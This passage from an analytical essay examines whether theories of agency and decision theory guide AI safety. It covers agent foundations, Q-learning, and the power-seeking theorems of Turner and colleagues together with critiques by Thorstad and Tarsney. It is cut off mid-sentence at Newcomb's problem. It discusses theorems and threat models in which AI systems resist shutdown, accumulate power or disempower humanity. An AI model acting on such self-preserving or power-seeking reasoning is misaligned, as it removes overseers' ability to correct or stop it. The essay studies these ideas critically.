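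The posterior plays much the same role here as the world model does in Guaranteed Safe AI. Under the theorem, a Predictor is dangerous if the posterior implies that it would cause too much harm, whether or not it actually would. If the data misleadingly suggest that a compound is harmless, a Predictor that recommends it can count as safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit and treat the adequacy of the data as a separate question.

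Experiments could show that the bound is less reassuring than it looks. Researchers could train many Predictors, sort them by loss and search each band for dangerous ones. If they found many, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would not be small. Finding none would prove little, because the fraction of dangerous Predictors could be too small to show up in a sample but still too large for safety once training has multiplied it.

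For readers who doubt that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small, the paper gives a simpler argument that uses neither $C_{\text{bad}}$ nor $R_{\text{shell}}$. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and it would then be as safe as the posterior with its guardrail. But this result describes a limit that no actual training run can reach.

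## The case that a theory can serve as inspiration

### What the theorists say they are doing

Many people who work on formal theories of agency do not think those theories are true of AI systems. Rice and Manheim quote Abram Demski denying that there is a "true decision theory out there in the world", or a true rationality, or even a true notion of intelligence. He works on agent foundations because he is still confused about whatever people use those words to describe, and making AI safe seems fairly hopeless to him while he remains confused. Elsewhere he wrote that if he became a thorough anti-realist about rationality, he would still think the research was about as important.

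Rob Bensinger, also at MIRI, wrote that its researchers studied decision theory because it contains a cluster of confusing problems, not because they wanted to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". He takes the confusion as a sign that people misunderstand something basic about good reasoning. One of these problems is how to reason about counterfactuals, meaning what would happen if an agent did something it may not in fact do. Bensinger accepts that someone who knew no probability theory could build a machine that reasons with probabilities, since evolution built people that way. But the builder could not tell in advance which designs were promising, or trace a fault to its cause.

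Yudkowsky expects only a little of the mathematics to reach real systems. He thinks the techniques usable in a safe AI will probably have very simple cores that take about three paragraphs to explain. His example is Judea Pearl's work on causal models. The basic idea of drawing an arrow from each cause to its effects is much simpler than the proofs Pearl built on it. Yudkowsky wrote that the complicated parts "will not carry over to real AIs later". This is a more modest hope than his rocket dialogue suggests, because a flight to the Moon depends on detailed calculations as well as on the idea of gravity.

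The precedents these researchers cite also set a higher standard than their disclaimers do. Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, compared the study of counterfactuals to the discovery that gravity weakens with the square of distance, which is a very accurate law. riceissa noticed that MIRI's other precedents, such as the work of Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, are precise mathematical theories too. These examples show that a theory can guide engineers without being a blueprint, but not that an inaccurate theory can do so.

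Wei Dai, who first proposed a theory called updateless decision theory, was more explicit about what he wanted from the subject. He listed four purposes:

- learning about the nature of rationality and philosophy, including whether there is a correct theory of rationality to find
- understanding how AI systems could fail because of flawed decision procedures
- making progress on puzzles such as free will
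- putting human rationality on firmer foundations

Dai also said that decision theory research was not meant to supply a correct theory that engineers would use as a specification for a superintelligent AI, or to support arguments that a particular AI is free of decision-theoretic flaws. Both uses would make decision theory a premise, and Dai doubts that people will settle the subject firmly enough for that in the foreseeable future. One reader objected that most of the purposes he did give would justify many other kinds of research equally well. Dai replied that he was explaining his own interest, not ranking decision theory above other work. Only the purpose about flawed decision procedures is specific to AI safety.

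Statisticians who use decision theory face a similar misunderstanding. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) describes a "kneejerk reaction" in which critics assume that anyone who uses the theory claims to know the truth. One use it defends is working out what problem people implicitly assume when they choose how to present data. The theory can do this even if no reader of the data decides as it prescribes.

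Some theorists do expect to find something true. Alex Altair, in *Agent foundations* (2025), is "pretty sure" that there are natural concepts of a powerful optimiser and of a corrigible agent (one that lets people correct it). He expects theorems about these concepts to help people build safe systems. He finds it hard to see how experiments could help, because powerful agents don't exist yet and current AI models don't show the phenomenon he studies. He points out that Turing worked out much of the theory of computation by thinking, and that people devised the first general-purpose programming languages before they had machines to run them.

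One reader replied at length to Altair's post, objecting that people and current AI models are already somewhat like agents. If a theory of agency doesn't help explain either, there is little reason to expect it to fit the first powerful AI. The reader added that computation may be unusually easy to formalise, and that most mathematics is never applied. Another reader answered that Galileo, Einstein and others reached important concepts by thought alone. That is a fair defence of thinking as a source of ideas, but physicists relied on those ideas only after testing them. Using Altair's theorems to make a system safe without experiments would treat them as premises rather than as inspiration.

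### Four arguments and what they require

The four arguments that Rice and Manheim distinguish require different things of a theory. The most modest, which they call incidental utility, is that agent foundations research produces something useful for safety, whether or not it is more important than other work. They give Dai's interest in flawed decision procedures as an example. The theory does not have to be true for this argument to hold, but it does have to point to failures that real systems could have. One objection is that research on reasoning may help people build more capable AI sooner, which would leave less time for safety work. Dai has given this as a reason he no longer works on decision theory.

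The deconfusion argument, which does not need a true theory either, is the much bolder claim that there is no hope of aligning advanced AI until people are less confused about agency and reasoning. Soares expects the benefits to be spread across many problems. A basic understanding of counterfactual reasoning, for example, might help with both AI systems that deceive people and ones with unstable goals. Such a diffuse benefit is hard to test, because no particular failure would show that the research had not helped. Critics also reply that studying machine learning systems directly reduces confusion too. To show that agent foundations is necessary, its supporters would have to show that the other approaches leave some important confusion unresolved.

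Precise specification is the view that researchers can, and must, find a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up. Demski expects people to manage this at some point. This is compatible with his denial that a true decision theory exists, because the theory has to be true only of what they build. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, seems to doubt that such a theory exists, because he suspects that the details of good reasoning are messy. Daniel Dewey, who assessed this research for the funder Open Philanthropy, worried that a theory might exist but be impractical to apply. He pointed out that AIXI doesn't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems.

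The prediction argument is the most demanding, since it needs a theory that is true of AI systems in general. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who makes it, although some critics seem to assume that MIRI does. John Wentworth does make it, and compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics. A gas has too many molecules for physicists to calculate its pressure from each one, so they use averages instead. Wentworth wants a theory that would similarly let people predict things about an AI system that they can't work out from its individual parts. Bensinger, commenting on riceissa's post, doubted that anyone could have such a theory while advanced AI was still a new technology.

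### Kosoy's weaker plans

Vanessa Kosoy prefers to classify this work by how strong a guarantee of safety it could give. Her Plan A, a practical algorithm with a proof that it is aligned, uses theory as a premise. In Plan B, researchers also define alignment mathematically and have a practical algorithm, but they prove alignment only for a different algorithm that is too slow or otherwise impractical to use. They then argue, informally and from experiments, that the practical algorithm is as well aligned as the impractical one.

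Under Plan C, researchers have no proof of alignment, but they have enough theory to model every way in which a system could fail, and they argue less formally that their algorithm avoids all of them. Kosoy compares this to the study of overfitting, in which a system learns the accidents of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Theorists measure how prone a family of rules is to this. One measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules that call every number above some threshold "high" and the rest "low" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label a single number either way but cannot call the smaller of two numbers high and the larger one low. Another measure, Rademacher complexity, captures how well the rules can fit labels assigned by coin toss. Kosoy thinks such concepts make reasoning about overfitting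 more precise even when nobody can calculate them for a practical system.

These measures can also mislead. Large neural networks can often memorise randomly assigned labels perfectly, which makes them look extremely prone to overfitting, yet the same networks can do well on new examples when the labels are real. The measures correctly identify a risk of overfitting but don't show whether a particular network will overfit.

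Both plans use theory as more than a source of ideas. Plan B fails if the mathematical definition of alignment leaves out something that matters, and Plan C fails if the theory has missed a way for the system to go wrong. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes several failures that Plan C would have to cover. A model can do well in training and then act unsafely because its inputs change, an adversary writes a worst-case prompt, its reward is misspecified or human oversight fails. A designer can check a system against each item on such a list, but experience with the system won't show that the list is complete.

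In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her research group, Kosoy still aims to prove that alignment methods work under "clear, well-defined assumptions".

### From Q-learning to deep Q-learning

Kosoy's example of Plan B comes from reinforcement learning. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is a way for a program to learn from rewards which action to take in each situation, or state. The program keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for every state $s$ and action $a$. The number estimates how much reward will follow if the program takes that action and then acts as well as it can, with later rewards counting for less. Each time the program acts, it receives a reward $r$, arrives in a new state $s'$ and adjusts one entry:

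$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves, and the discount $\gamma$ sets how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. Suppose the old entry is 2, the step size is 0.5, the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9 and the best entry for the new state is 4. The new estimate of the action's value is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. This is 2.6 higher than the old entry, so the program raises the entry by half of that, to 3.3.

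The value of 4 was itself only an estimate, but the table can still become accurate because the discount shrinks errors. Only nine-tenths of any error in the next state's value carries over into the current entry. If the program could update the whole table at once, with exact averages over everything that might happen, the largest error would shrink by at least a tenth each time, so an error of 10 would fall below 1 within 22 rounds. A real program updates one entry at a time from noisy experience, but Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table still converges to the correct values under certain conditions.

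Deep Q-learning, which researchers at DeepMind developed to play Atari video games, replaces the table with a neural network. The network takes in the screen and puts out a value for each possible action. It breaks most of the conditions:

| Condition for convergence | Why it matters | Deep Q-learning on Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Every state and action has its own entry | Correcting one value leaves the others alone | Broken: all the values depend on the same network weights |
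| The program tries every action in every state again and again without end | Otherwise some entries stay wrong | Broken: most possible screens never come up |
| The step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on | Entries can move as far as they need to, and the noise averages out | Broken: the basic step size stayed fixed |
| What happens next depends only on the current state and action | Otherwise one entry mixes up different situations | Only roughly met: the network saw the last four frames, so that it could tell which way a ball was moving |
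| Rewards are bounded and the discount is below 1 | The values stay finite and errors shrink | Met |

Losing the separate entries is particularly serious. Suppose a program uses one shared number to estimate the value of state A as $w$ and the value of state B as $2w$. There are no rewards, so both values should be 0. If $w$ is 1 and the program moves from A to B, the rule moves the estimate for A toward 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. With a step size of 0.5, $w$ rises to 1.4. This also raises the estimate for B from 2 to 2.8, so the next move from A to B increases $w$ again. After ten such updates $w$ is about 29, and it keeps growing unless the program learns enough from other moves to bring it back down. In a table, updating A would leave the entry for B unchanged, so the error could not keep compounding.

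In 2015 DeepMind reported that deep Q-learning still reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. The designers knew that learning could become unstable in this way and added two safeguards. The program stored its past moves and learnt from random samples of them, and it took its learning targets from a copy of the network that it updated only occasionally. In DeepMind's tests on the game Breakout, the program scored about 317 with both safeguards and about 3 with neither.

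The designers took the update rule from the theory, along with the idea that a good set of values is one that agrees with itself from one state to the next. Theorists had also shown how learning could fail when values share parameters, so the designers knew what to guard against, much as in Plan C. The theory's guarantee did not extend to deep Q-learning. Confidence in the method came from its scores, and the Breakout results show how little the update rule achieved without the safeguards. Because the inspiration came from a true theorem about a different algorithm, the example only weakly supports borrowing theories that are not accurate about anything.

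A comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* suggests that a guarantee may exist after all. The commenter expects any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm to have vanishing regret in the long run, on average over some natural range of environments. Regret is the reward that a program misses by not knowing the best policy from the start. The commenter believes deep reinforcement learning has this property too, but that nobody yet knows how to describe the right range of environments or how quickly the regret vanishes. If so, theory would eventually explain why the practical method works. But the commenter also wouldn't call an algorithm reasonable without this property, which makes the claim hard to refute. Designers couldn't use the guarantee until someone had worked out the range of environments and the rate.

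Researchers could also fail safely when extending Q-learning to deep Q-learning. If a program played Breakout badly, it got a low score and they could try again. For Plan B to work the same way, researchers would need a measure of alignment as reliable as a game score, and a system that could do no serious harm while they looked for its faults.

### How far from the theory a design can be

Rohin Shah's doubts about building in layers also apply to inspiration. He thinks an imprecise theory can help only one step away from the thing being built, and he puts agent foundations at least two steps away from advanced AI. But he makes an exception for conceptual work that is directly about AI safety. People used to say "we could just unplug" a dangerous AI system. Researchers corrected this by pointing out that the system would have a reason to resist. They didn't need a precise theory of agency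 to do so, and their conclusion is about the systems that people worry about. Shah called this result important and counted it as one step away. His impression was that most current agent foundations work was further off.

Kosoy replied that the work has closer connections to her own plans. Human values probably concern a world that people are part of, so an AI system that learns these values may need a theory of agents embedded in their world. A theory of counterfactuals could help translate a user's knowledge from her point of view to the system's. These are reasons to study both topics, but they don't show that an imprecise account of either would be good enough.

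Shah said that recent work in agent foundations was of little use for understanding AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Daniel Filan agreed, but pointed out that older theories, such as probability theory and game theory, had a lot to do with how people built such systems. He thought the question was whether the new research could be as successful. This does not refute Shah, because he objects to imprecise theories, and probability theory and game theory are precise.

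Neural networks are a better counterexample. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as simple switches that are either on or off, which is a poor description of a brain. Their idea led to early learning machines such as Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron and, after many more steps, to today's networks. It could inspire designs so far removed from the original because engineers tested each new one and did not rely on the account of neurons being right. Shah's limit seems correct for people who build on a theory without checking it again, but it is too strict for people who can test what they build at every step.

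A finding that an approach fails may carry over from an idealised theory to practice more safely than other conclusions. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes that if an approach is already inefficient for ideal, capable agents, people should avoid it in practice, where some agents will malfunction or refuse to cooperate. An approach that works for ideal agents may still fail with real ones. Ruling out approaches this way depends on the real problem being at least as hard as the ideal one, and sometimes it is easier. For example, finding the shortest route through thousands of towns can take a computer impossibly long, but a delivery company needs only a reasonably short route, which is much easier to find.

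Copying what an ideal agent does is riskier. Weatherson, in *The End of Decision Theory*, argues that decision theory describes what an idealised decider does, and that this helps to explain real behaviour when the differences between the decider and us are small enough to ignore. He rejects the common view that its purpose is to help people make better decisions. Much of what ideal deciders do makes sense only because they are unlike us, so we shouldn't imitate them. For example, an agent that never makes arithmetic mistakes has no reason to check its sums, but an accountant does. The same caution applies to designers who copy a feature from a model of a perfect reasoner into an imperfect machine.

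Richard Ngo wants the field to take more inspiration from cognitive science and less from mathematics and logic. In a comment on riceissa's post, he said he was very excited about deconfusion and about imprecise theories of rationality and intelligence, but not about trying to reach them through precise technical research. He also admitted that some of his past criticisms had missed what mattered to the people doing the work, partly because nobody had explained their position clearly enough to criticise. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he expresses respect for an organisation that takes seriously the idea that "deep, principled theories of intelligence" remain to be discovered.

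Cognitive science has the advantage of studying real minds, with limited memory and attention, and its researchers can test their theories on people. But a theory that fits people may not fit a neural network, which has different limits and learns differently. Designers who borrow from such a theory would still have to find out which parts apply to the systems they are building.

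## The case that borrowed theories mislead

A false theory can mislead designers even if they test the ideas it suggests and drop the ones that fail, because they can test only the ideas that occur to them. A theory also affects which problems people think are worth solving and which answers look natural, and tests of a finished design won't show that its designers spent years on the wrong problem.

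### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 Richard Ngo described a mindset he called "realism about rationality". He named it after moral realism, and a scientific realist need not share it. Realists about rationality expect intelligence to be like momentum, which is mass times velocity and which physicists can prove things about. Ngo expects it to be more like an organism's fitness, because the intelligence of people, animals and neural networks is messy. Fitness is, roughly, an organism's success at leaving descendants. Biologists need the concept, but they can't write down a simple equation for an animal's fitness, because it depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings.

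An argument with a friend prompted the essay. Ngo had said that evolution gave people a jumble of moral intuitions, so it was fine if some of them contradicted each other. The friend replied that this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime and adopting it as an axiom. The friend also thought contradictory preferences would break the thinking of a much more intelligent version of Ngo. Ngo answered that a much smarter mind could still be made of parts that don't quite agree, and that there might be no single correct way to make him smarter. Someone who agrees with the friend will want to work out which consistent set of values a powerful AI should find in people, but if Ngo is right, there may be no such set.

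Ngo wanted to explain his position more than to prove it. The messiness of minds doesn't rule out a simple theory of them, since gases are messy too and still follow a simple law.

Abram Demski objected that he and others around MIRI already thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum. Fitness is still central to evolutionary theory, which explains why different animals have so much in common, and biologists would be much worse off without it. Demski wants a similar theory for rational agents. He also pointed out that biologists have built on the concept of fitness, for instance in kin selection theory, which explains why animals help their relatives.

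Ngo doubted that perfect rationality is a meaningful concept. One animal can be fitter than another, but "perfect fitness" doesn't seem to mean anything, even to someone who knows evolutionary theory. Likewise, one system can be more intelligent than another even if perfect rationality doesn't exist. If it doesn't, research on ideal agents such as AIXI describes a maximum that intelligence doesn't have. Einstein learned a great deal from thought experiments about extreme speeds, but Ngo was unsure whether anyone could have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that lived forever or had unlimited offspring. He suspects that its discoverers relied mainly on observing real organisms.

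Demski partly agreed, saying that agent foundations research may overemphasize the limit of perfect reasoning, but he added that much of the work starts with a perfect reasoner in order to make it less perfect. Logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, describes how a reasoner with limited computing power can improve over time, though the method still needs an enormous amount of it. Ngo replied that this approach won't make much progress if its starting point is incoherent. Demski thinks the starting point is already justified, because statisticians find probability theory extremely useful. By this stage both wanted a theory of intelligence but disagreed about whether to start from ideal reasoners or from real minds.

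### Suggestive names

People who borrow a theory usually borrow its vocabulary too. In *Dreams of AI alignment*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2024) warns that technical names can introduce conclusions without argument. He took the point from a 1976 memo by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. Programmers at the time gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, and McDermott thought these names misled many people, especially the programmers themselves. He suggested calling the program's main loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 did some of the work of understanding. He also remarked that if people had called machine translation "word-by-word text manipulation", the researchers might still be getting government money.

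Turner's list includes "reward", "agent", "optimal" and "power-seeking". "Reward" suggests something a system enjoys or wants, though it is only a training score. Someone who reads that an agent "maximises reward" may conclude, without further argument, that the trained system will want a high score. Turner estimates that he wasted about 3,000 hours because of such "word games".

Several readers thought he was blaming words for bad reasoning. One said that his own use of "expectation" meant a weighted average, not a feeling of anticipation, and that he didn't want to prove this each time. He proposed that anyone who thinks a word has led to a false conclusion should replace it with a neutral description and show where the argument fails. This seems a fair test, but it works only on arguments that people have already made. It can't identify questions that a researcher never asked because a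 word made the answer seem obvious.

Turner had a result of his own to which the test applies. Its title is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

### The power-seeking theorems

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Critics replied that it attributes human instincts to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to show that the tendency could arise without such instincts. Rohin Shah, whose doubts about imprecise theories came up earlier, was a co-author.

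Their model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, a list of actions and the probability that each action will take the agent from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is optimal if no other policy earns more total reward. As in Q-learning, a discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

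The power of a state is how well an agent that starts there can do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from state $s$ onwards if the reward function is $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

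Suppose a robot can go left or right. If it goes left, it switches off for good. If it goes right, it enters a hallway that leads to a kitchen, a laboratory and a garden, and it must stay in whichever it picks. Let each state's reward be a random number between 0 and 1. The reward for being off is 0.5 on average, so the power of the off state is 0.5. From the hallway, the robot can pick the best of three places, which has a reward of 0.75 on average, so the power of the hallway is 0.75.

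The theorems hold even if rewards aren't random in this way. Any four different numbers, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. A robot that cares only about its long-run average reward should head for the 10. The off state gets the 10 in six of the assignments, and one of the other three states gets it in the remaining 18. Staying on is therefore optimal in three quarters of the assignments, whatever the four numbers are.

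The proof works by swapping. The top row of this table is a reward function that favours switching off, and each of the other rows swaps the reward for being off with the reward for one of the other places:

| Off | Kitchen | Laboratory | Garden | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Switch off |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 0 | Stay on |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 10 | Stay on |

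Each reward function that favours switching off yields three that favour staying on, and no two functions that favour switching off yield the same one. If there were 999 places to go instead of three, staying on would be optimal for 99.9 per cent of permutations.

Turner and colleagues proved a more cautious general result. If an agent can end up in a given state or in at least one other, then for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up in that state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on a "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. So avoiding the ghosts is optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

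"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concludes that agents which maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. It conjectures that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when later rewards count for nearly as much as earlier ones. The paper does not prove this, and acknowledges that it has no formal account of when power-seeking takes power from others. It also notes that its theorems count permutations without showing how likely each one is, and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function.

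### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner explained the theorems in a blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. In May 2023 he added a note at the top, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

The theorems are about the policy that would earn the most reward. But training responds only to what a network has done, and may leave it with only a habit, like the litter-collecting robot's. Suppose trainers reward the robot at the fork for reaching the laboratory, and it learns to turn right at forks. The optimal policy would avoid the off state wherever it was, but the trained robot might turn right even in a building where turning right switches it off.

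In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) finds little support for the claim that future language models will threaten humanity's survival without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task. He still worries about people who turn AI models into agents and set them to work on large projects, and about misuse by governments.

By the time he added the note, he had already co-written a paper that does not assume optimality. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider any procedure that takes some setting $\theta$ and produces a choice. The setting could be a reward function, but it needn't be. Let $A$ be a small set of outcomes, such as being off, and let $B$ be a larger set. Let $f(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the procedure picks something in $A$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there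 is a swap $\phi$ such that, for every setting $\theta$,

$$f(A\mid\theta) > f(B\mid\theta) \;\Rightarrow\; f(B\mid\phi\theta) > f(A\mid\phi\theta)$$

The swap turns every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$. If there are $n$ such swaps and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least $n$ times as many permutations favour $B$ as favour $A$. For the robot at the fork, $n$ is 3.

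A procedure can be retargetable without maximising anything. One example is a machine with a dial numbered 1 to 6 that switches itself off at 1 and stays on at the other five settings. A machine that switches itself off at every setting isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple. Deep Q-learning never got out of the first room, so no change to the rewards for items elsewhere could have made it leave. An algorithm that explores better might stay in the first room for the key when keys are worth more than swords, and leave to fetch a sword when swords are worth more. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, since a good method is one that people can use for many different tasks.

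The new theorem answers part of Turner's later complaint. It applies even if a trained system doesn't maximise reward or care about it, as long as changing the reward during training changes where the system ends up. Researchers would have to find out by experiment whether this condition holds for the way people train large networks. The paper argues only informally that it does, and it still counts settings without showing which ones designers are likely to choose.

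### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support the fear that AI will take over. He separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second, a stronger claim, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue power. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third and strongest claim, that these agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

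The theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown, and an agent could resist being switched off without wanting to take over. "Power" in the theorems also means only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent could seek power to save the whales. Thorstad accepts that avoiding shutdown matters in a different way, because if an AI system were already trying to disempower humanity, people couldn't count on being able to switch it off.

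His cleverest objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which the modeller replaces the single off state with a large network of states where the machine does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The machine can move around in Dreamland but can never leave. If the robot at the fork had nine such states to choose from on the left and still had three places on the right, nine of the twelve end states would be in Dreamland, so going left would be optimal for three quarters of the permutations instead of one quarter.

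This leaves a defender of the theorems with an awkward choice. If most agents would enter Dreamland, people could remove the danger by building one. If a sensible agent would instead value all nine states about equally, because counting one sheep is much like counting another, then we can predict little about what it will do from the number of states. But then it was also a mistake to infer anything from shutdown being a single state. A defender could reply that we should count only the differences that real reward functions reflect. That seems right, but identifying those differences requires information about real reward functions, which the theorems were meant to do without.

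Thorstad also questions why permutations should matter, since an agent acts on the values it has, not on a shuffled version of them. Permutations might matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the shuffled values, but Thorstad argues that counting them doesn't show this. He imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder. Helping her comes first in only a quarter of the permutations of his values, just as switching off does for the robot. But nobody would infer that he had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing and his capacity to learn made some values far more likely than others.

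How much this helps depends on how well training can instil values the way an upbringing does. Counting permutations is irrelevant if designers have good control over what a system values. Otherwise its values may be partly accidental, and the number of ways to go wrong matters again. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent system could see that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity even if its moral learning were far from perfect. As part of his evidence, he cites asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave good moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the right answer, but a reply in a chat is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the power to act.

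*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, includes a further objection, which Thorstad calls the wise fool problem. The theorems use simple tools from reinforcement learning to describe agents, while the fear is about agents clever enough to overpower everyone. This objection seems weaker than the others, because the theorems are about which behaviour earns the most reward, and an agent could work that out by any kind of thinking, however sophisticated.

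Under the heading "Nothing from nothing", Thorstad agrees with the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that theorists can't reach an alarming conclusion from almost no assumptions about what AI systems are like, as they had hoped to. Anyone who wants to show that AI systems will seek power in a dangerous way has to make assumptions about how people build and train them, how well the systems learn, and what they come to want. They should also say exactly what they mean by "power".

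### Spherical cows

Before Turner changed his mind, he defended the theorems against Ngo in an online discussion. Ngo had said it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, since the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. Turner compared this to objecting that real cows aren't spheres, a reference to the physicists' joke about modelling a cow as a sphere. Someone who starts with the sphere and then considers which differences matter may get further than someone who refuses to simplify.

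Ngo replied that simple models aren't necessarily useful, and that some leave people understanding less than before. He gave the example of behaviourism in psychology, which tried to explain behaviour without reference to thoughts. He compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet that lists the best action for every situation. In very simple cases, having a cheat sheet looks the same as being skilled, but a theory of cheat sheets doesn't explain skill. He also said that Turner could model the cow as a sphere only by giving it infinite weight, and that it then seemed to roll downhill because it was swallowing the hill.

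Turner's best reply was that we can often predict what a capable agent won't do even when we can't predict what it will do. He didn't know how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that most goals are easier to achieve by staying switched on, a very intelligent system can see it too. This argument works without perfect optimality, but it requires the system to have goals of the relevant kind, which Ngo also doubted. For all anyone knew, he said, training might tend to produce systems that follow rules instead of planning for outcomes.

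Turner later wrote that Ngo had been "very right" and that ignoring him had been a serious error that made Turner's own work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems reveal something interesting about systems that plan using goals of their own, but not about policies that are optimal for a reward function, which would mean the mathematics was sound but misapplied.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), written after the first version of Thorstad's paper, Christian Tarsney defends a similar application of the idea. He thinks there is "a non-trivial grain of truth" in the claim that agents tend to seek power. His agents maximise expected utility, and they make a series of choices that lead to a final outcome instead of collecting rewards. To represent ignorance about what an agent wants, he draws its utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome over any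 other, rules out no utility function in advance and gives zero probability to indifference between all outcomes.

On this account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Tarsney proves that if one option offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the first option extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. An agent that has been destroyed is left with a single lottery, which it could probably also have had by surviving and doing nothing. So most goals give an agent a reason to want to survive.

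But real choices rarely have this form, because most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose, because which option gives more power depends on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3.

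This supports Thorstad's point about method, since even on Tarsney's defence we need information about an agent's goals before we can predict much. The exception is an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power. Such power would let it bring about almost any outcome it liked, so it would have little reason to refuse it unless its prospects were already excellent or it would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. But if future AI systems live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from all-powerful and seeking power is risky, the theorems may reveal little about how those systems will behave.

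Tarsney compares his results to theorems about games that repeat forever. Economists learn from these theorems even though no real game repeats forever. But the players in many real games do at least meet again, as they do in the theorems, whereas nobody knows whether the goals of trained AI systems resemble random ones. Tarsney doesn't claim that they do, and he allows that training might reliably produce systems with no interest in power.

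## Whether an AI's decision theory has to be the right one

The theorems about power-seeking use decision theory to describe agents. Philosophers also use it to say how agents should choose, and they have disagreed about that since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. If an AI system is safe only when it follows the right decision theory, its designers have to settle that disagreement first.

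### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a woman sees a transparent box containing a thousand dollars and an opaque box containing either a million dollars or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very accurate predictor has already forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She knows all this and wants as much money as possible.

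*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains that Nozick saw two seemingly valid ways to reason about Newcomb's problem. If the player takes only the opaque box, the predictor has probably foreseen it and she will probably get the million. But the money is already there or it isn't, and either way she gets a thousand dollars more by taking both boxes. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes this as a conflict between maximising expected utility and the principle of dominance, which forbids choosing an option that is worse whatever the facts are.

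Someone who follows evidential decision theory treats her own choice as evidence, and picks the option that makes a good outcome most likely. Let $p$ be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice she makes. In dollars, she expects

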